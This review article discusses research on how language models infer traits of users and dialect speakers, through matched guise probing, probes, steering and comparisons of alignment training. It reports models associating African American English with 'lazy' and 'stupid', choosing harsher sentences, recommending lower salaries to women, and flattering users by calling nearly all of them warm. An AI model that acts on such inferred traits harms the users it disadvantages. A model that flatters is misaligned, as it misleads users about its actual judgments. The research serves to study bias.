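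The team took 2,019 tweets in African American English and paired each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation starts "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability of various trait words coming next. The prompts never mentioned race. For each trait word, the score is

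association = average over pairs of log [ P(word | African American English version) / P(word | standard version) ]

In an invented example, a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.0006 after the original tweet and 0.0004 after the translation. The log ratio is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the model associates "lazy" more strongly with the original tweet's dialect.

SocioT keeps the text the same and changes the speaker, and its published formula leaves the probability of the prefix phrase in the score. Matched guise probing avoids this problem by keeping the trait word the same and changing the text. If "lazy" is a rare word, its rarity lowers its probability after both texts, so the effect largely cancels. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that their scores don't depend on how probable a trait word is to begin with.

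The study tested 12 models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. The five words that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the five traits that Americans most often chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The associations were much more favourable when the prompts named a race instead of including a tweet in the dialect. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the top traits were all positive when the prompt named the race and all negative when it contained only text in the dialect.

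The team also asked the models to decide imaginary trials in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence. The models chose conviction for 68.7% of texts in African American English and 62.1% of texts in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standard English texts. They also tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The experiments show that dialect alone can change a model's choice, although no court works like this.

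One weakness of the paired tweets is that paid workers produced the standard versions by translating the African American English originals, and the translations may be blander. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the tests with unpaired tweets that people had written in each dialect and got consistent results. They also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling couldn't explain the stereotypes.

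### What later dialect studies found

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they rated the tweets separately, all three rated the standard versions as more articulate, with effect sizes of about 0.6 to 0.7, but gave both versions nearly the same ratings for determination.

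The gaps grew when the models rated both versions side by side, as an employer might compare applicants. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average. Some Llama models didn't show the same increase, so the pattern may not be general.

These prompts were about the tweet's content, not its author, so a low rating for articulation may apply only to the wording. The original prompts, which begin "a person who says", are better evidence of what a model attributes to people.

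Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, which they describe as contrary to the earlier work. But Hofmann and colleagues replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "White", while the newer study kept the tweets and added the name of the dialect. Developers train models to avoid open racism, and that training may work when a prompt names a race but have little effect when it names a dialect.

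Research on German fits this explanation. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found significant bias in 117 of the 120 combinations it tested in an association task. In 44 of 60 tests, the bias differed significantly between prompts that named a dialect and prompts that used it, and in about 70% of those 44 it was stronger when the dialect was named. The models also tended to associate dialect speakers with friendliness, as people do. A single measure of favourable or unfavourable bias would hide this combination of warmth and low competence.

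### Warmth and competence inside the model

Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, directly studied warmth and competence, the two dimensions of the stereotype content model. They first asked three small open models, two Llama models and OLMo-2, to write messages from imaginary users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". Using 131 traits related to warmth and 104 related to competence, they collected about 275,000 messages from each model.

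They then showed each model its own messages and asked, "What is your impression of me?", with a choice between "warm" and "cold" or between "competent" and "incompetent". The models answered "warm" for 96% to 100% of the messages, although more than half of those written for a warmth trait were supposed to come from cold users. Their accuracy was therefore about 50%, and always answering "warm" would have done as well.

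The models did better when asked about "the author of the following text". Llama 3.1 8B then identified warmth correctly 81% of the time, so it could evidently tell warm messages from cold ones, even though it almost never described the person asking as cold. A chatbot's flattering description of its user is therefore poor evidence of what it has inferred from the user's writing.

Deas and McKeown used linear probes to get a measure that doesn't rely on the models' answers. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from the numbers inside a model as it processes a text. Here, the label was the trait used to generate the message. The best probes were right 80% to 90% of the time for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. They mostly did better than classifiers that only counted words.

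Four language-technology researchers also compared pairs of messages and judged which user seemed warmer or more competent. Their choices matched the requested traits well, with a kappa of 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence. The labels therefore correspond to differences that human readers notice, which is some evidence that the models' idea of a warm user is similar to people's.

But the probes were trained on caricatured messages, such as one from a "caring, unintelligent" user that contains "i dont no alot bout computors". A probe trained on such examples could learn to detect bad spelling, and its score for a real message would then be weak evidence of any wider impression the model has of the user. Real tweets scored low on both dimensions, as expected if the competence probe scores informal writing as incompetent. Tweets in African American English scored lower still, especially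 for competence, including when the researchers compared texts with matching content.

### Do these impressions affect the answers?

Deas and McKeown applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations and had a much larger model rate the replies from 1 to 9. Replies to messages that the probes classed as warm or competent got higher ratings. After controlling for message and reply length, moving the warmth probe's output from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.6 to 2.9, depending on the model. For competence, the factor was 1.4 to 2.5. Replies to messages with the highest possible competence score also contained 50% to 69% fewer hedging terms than replies to messages with the lowest.

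These are correlations. A clear, well-written question is easier to answer than a muddled one, whatever the model infers about the writer. The larger model may also have rated replies higher when the conversation was pleasant. A stronger test would be to rewrite a question to sound warmer or more competent without changing what it asks, though this would still change the text as well as the model's impression of the writer.

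Researchers can avoid changing the text by changing the model's activity, a technique called steering. They take a direction associated with an attribute and add it to the model's activations:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

The number α sets the strength and sign of the change. Wu and colleagues used this method on parts of a model that tracked the warmth and competence of social groups, and the model's descriptions shifted accordingly. Their experiments tested groups named in a prompt, such as doctors, not the person writing to the model.

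To measure what a model infers about its user, researchers need directions associated with the user. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, found such directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open chatbots. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined which parts of a message shift a model along these directions. It used 520 pairs of messages that differed in one feature, such as an emoji or a spelling mistake, and used probes to read Llama 3.2 3B's estimate of the user before and after each change.

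Adding one emoji changed the gender estimate in 15% of the relevant cases, always from male to female. More complex grammar tended to raise the education estimate, and typing errors tended to lower it. Luxury words such as "five-star" changed the estimate of socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, but words such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. Three other models showed similar patterns, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92.

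The gender probe has the same problem with its dividing line as SocioT. It gave a neutral question a 94% probability of coming from a man, and a message beginning "as a mum of three" a 50% probability. In log odds, the neutral question scored 2.75, the mother's message 0 and a father's equivalent message 5.5, so "mum" and "dad" moved the estimate equally far in opposite directions from a starting point that strongly favoured men. The difference between two messages' scores is therefore easier to interpret than either score alone.

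In one steering example from the post, a user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji moved the gender estimate to female, and the reply put more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance. That emphasis disappeared when the author kept the emoji but steered the model back towards "male". This suggests that the gender estimate, and not just the emoji, affected the reply, but a single example can't show how often this happens.

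### Raising the user's status

In 2026, the same author steered three small models' estimates of the user's socioeconomic status: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo-2 7B. Raising this estimate increased the salaries the models recommended by 141%, which would turn a recommendation of $60,000 into one of about $145,000. The author also found that the models recommended higher salaries to men than to women and wrote less encouraging replies to a woman who asked whether she should apply for a job.

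This is the most direct evidence here that a model's representation of its user can affect advice, because steering leaves the message unchanged. However, the 141% figure has no random baseline. Strong enough steering in any direction can disrupt a model's answers, so the effect supports this conclusion only if it is larger than that of random steering of the same strength. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) steers 13 user attributes in three open models and tests a random baseline over the same range of strengths.

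The direction may also encode more than status. Messages from richer users probably mention larger sums of money, so a direction learned from them could make large numbers more likely in general. Asking the steered model for the population of a town or the price of a loaf of bread would help check this. If those numbers rose too, the salary result would be weaker evidence of how the model treats rich users.

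The author then tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Outsiders can't change these models' activations, so the experiments varied the prompts instead. In one test, the models invented characters for given names. They gave José an income of about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for both.

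Another test gave details about the user over several turns. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating their flat. Both then asked the same question about salary. Gemini suggested about $147,500 for the first and $145,000 for the second, a difference of less than 2%. When the author then asked what each user earned, Gemini estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first and about $85,000 for the second. Claude showed a similar pattern, while GPT declined to give a figure but cited the same clues.

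Asking about income last prevented that question from influencing the advice. But it also means the experiment can't show whether Gemini had already estimated the user's income without using it in the advice, or estimated it only when asked.

Style had more influence on recommendations for books and travel. A request with an emoji and exclamation marks tended to get romance novels, while a blunter version tended to get science fiction and thrillers. The models often described the writer of the first request as probably a woman. The author suggests that training has taught the large models to use such impressions where that looks like personalisation, but not where it would look like discrimination. This is plausible, though a model may also recommend cheerful books in response to a cheerful message without estimating gender.

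The 141% figure comes from a change inside the model whose strength the author chose, while the 2% figure comes from clues in a conversation, so the two don't measure how much fairer the large models are. Running the Aspen conversation on the three small models would give a direct comparison. If their salary advice also differed by only 2%, the contrast would come from the method rather than the size or training of the models.

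### What alignment training changes

Alignment training, which developers use to make a model's behaviour match people's preferences, could plausibly make these impressions more favourable. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback, and found a noticeable improvement only when African Americans were explicitly named. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the traits associated with the named group rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For traits associated with the dialect, it was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference well within chance.

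Deas and McKeown suggest that this later training, which turns a model into an assistant, may also explain why models describe their users so favourably, but their evidence is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B described 48% of users as warm before the training and 96% after it. But the other two models already described at least 97% of users as warm before it, and all three already described nearly everyone as competent. The prompts for the models without this training were also slightly different.

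A larger study, described by Tak (2025) in *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)*, found no consistent effect of alignment. Tak and three colleagues compared models' impressions of nearly 26,000 artificial events, such as a professor praising a student, with the predictions of affect control theory, a mathematical model from sociology. According to the theory, people's impression of an event depends on who acts, what they do and whom they do it to.

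Most language models relied almost entirely on who was acting. According to a talk summary of the work, *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, the impressions were of gender, and the comparison included several versions of Llama 3 with different preference training. Tak reports that alignment made some models' preferences more extreme and moved others further from the theory's predictions. The shift was hard to predict in most cases.

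The theory's predictions are an imperfect standard, since a model could depart from them and still match how readers judge a particular text. The events also describe people other than the user. If a user writes "the professor praised the student", a model's impression of the professor doesn't show its impression of the user. Still, the result is a reason for caution when scoring an aligned chatbot's replies with GPT-2, which had no alignment training, because the two models may respond quite differently to the same social cues.

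### How the methods compare

| Method | Kept the same | Changed | Read out | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocioT | Text | Prefix phrase | Probability of phrase and text | Not tested |
| Matched guise probing | Prompt, and the text's meaning in one version | Dialect | Probability of a trait, job or verdict | Yes, in artificial decisions |
| Asking the model | Question | User's message | Model's answer | Not tested |
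| Warmth and competence probes | Probe | User's message | Internal activations | Correlation only |
| Single-feature edits | Rest of the message | One feature, such as an emoji | Probe's estimate | One example |
| Steering | User's message | Internal activations | Model's reply | Yes, in small models |
| Artificial events | Set of possible roles and actions | Who does what to whom | Impression of the event | Not tested |

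Among the methods that record a model's decisions, matched guise probing controls the text best, but it doesn't show which internal representation led to the decision. Steering changes a representation directly, but only as precisely as the researcher has identified it. A researcher could combine the two by asking a question in two dialects, then steering the model to remove the difference in its estimate of the user's competence. If the replies became equally good, that estimate would be a likely cause of the original difference in quality.

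SocioT is the only one of these methods that compares descriptions of the speaker placed before the text. That order suits research on how a reply sounds. To study what a model infers about a user, it would make more sense to put the description after the message, as matched guise probing does, because a chatbot also reads a user's message before responding to them.

### If a prefix score and a probe agree

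Suppose a researcher scores 2,000 user messages with both SocioT's warmth score and a warmth probe on Llama, and finds a correlation of 0.5. The two measures could be correlated to that degree for much simpler reasons than tracking the same attribution.

If both measures correlate with positive wording at 0.7, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 even if they have nothing else in common. This is plausible because text with a high SocioT warmth score tends to have a positive tone, and the messages that Llama wrote for warm users tend to contain positive emotion words.

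The two measures may disagree about other words. High-warmth text in SocioT contains more uses of "you", but in the messages Llama wrote, "you" was more typical of cold users. One of those messages begins "You need to understand me, I'm paying for this service". A chatbot often uses "you" to offer help, while a user may use it to complain, so the agreement between the two measures probably depends on whose text they score.

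Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to judge how much a probe adds to the wording. The method estimates a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the label, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts it. The share of the gap that the probe covers is

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the probe scores 0.45, with a floor of 0.40 and a ceiling of 0.70, it covers only 0.05 / 0.30, or about 17%, of the gap between floor and ceiling. With a floor of 0.10, the same score would cover 58%. Garg compared the results of four well-known probing studies, one of them about users' demographics, with a floor calculated from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

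A model may have an impression of its users even if a probe does no better than word counts, because a chatbot has only the conversation to go on and any accurate impression must come from the text. But such a result isn't evidence that the model has combined the clues in the text into an estimate of a person. Agreement with SocioT isn't evidence of this either, because SocioT also responds to the words.

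A better test would use messages in which the tone of the text differs from the character of the user. For example, a user might write, "My landlord says, 'Pay up or get out.' Could you help me answer politely?" Only the quotation is hostile. If it were replaced with a friendly one, the score from a probe that tracks the user's warmth should change little, while a score for the whole text may change a lot. Probes do sometimes mix user and text. In *What gives you away*, the mood probe only partly separated the user's feelings from the emotional tone of the conversation.

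Statements about the user could provide another test. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) trained probes on 2,500 artificial dialogues in which users revealed their gender, race and class. A researcher could train a similar probe for rank and then vary rank and style separately, for example by having a hospital director write "sorry, where do i click to print this?" If the probe's output depended on the job and SocioT's status score depended on the apology, the two would measure different things, even if they agreed on most ordinary messages.

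Only an intervention on a single model could show that the prefix scores and a warmth probe depend on the same representation. A researcher could train the probe on GPT-2, remove its direction from the model's activations and recalculate the SocioT scores. Suppose the gap between warm and cold texts fell from 0.10 to 0.03, while removing random directions left it at about 0.09. The prefix score would then depend heavily on the feature that the probe detects. But this would be a finding about GPT-2. To learn whether the same feature affects how a chatbot treats its users, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment on the chatbot and examine its replies.
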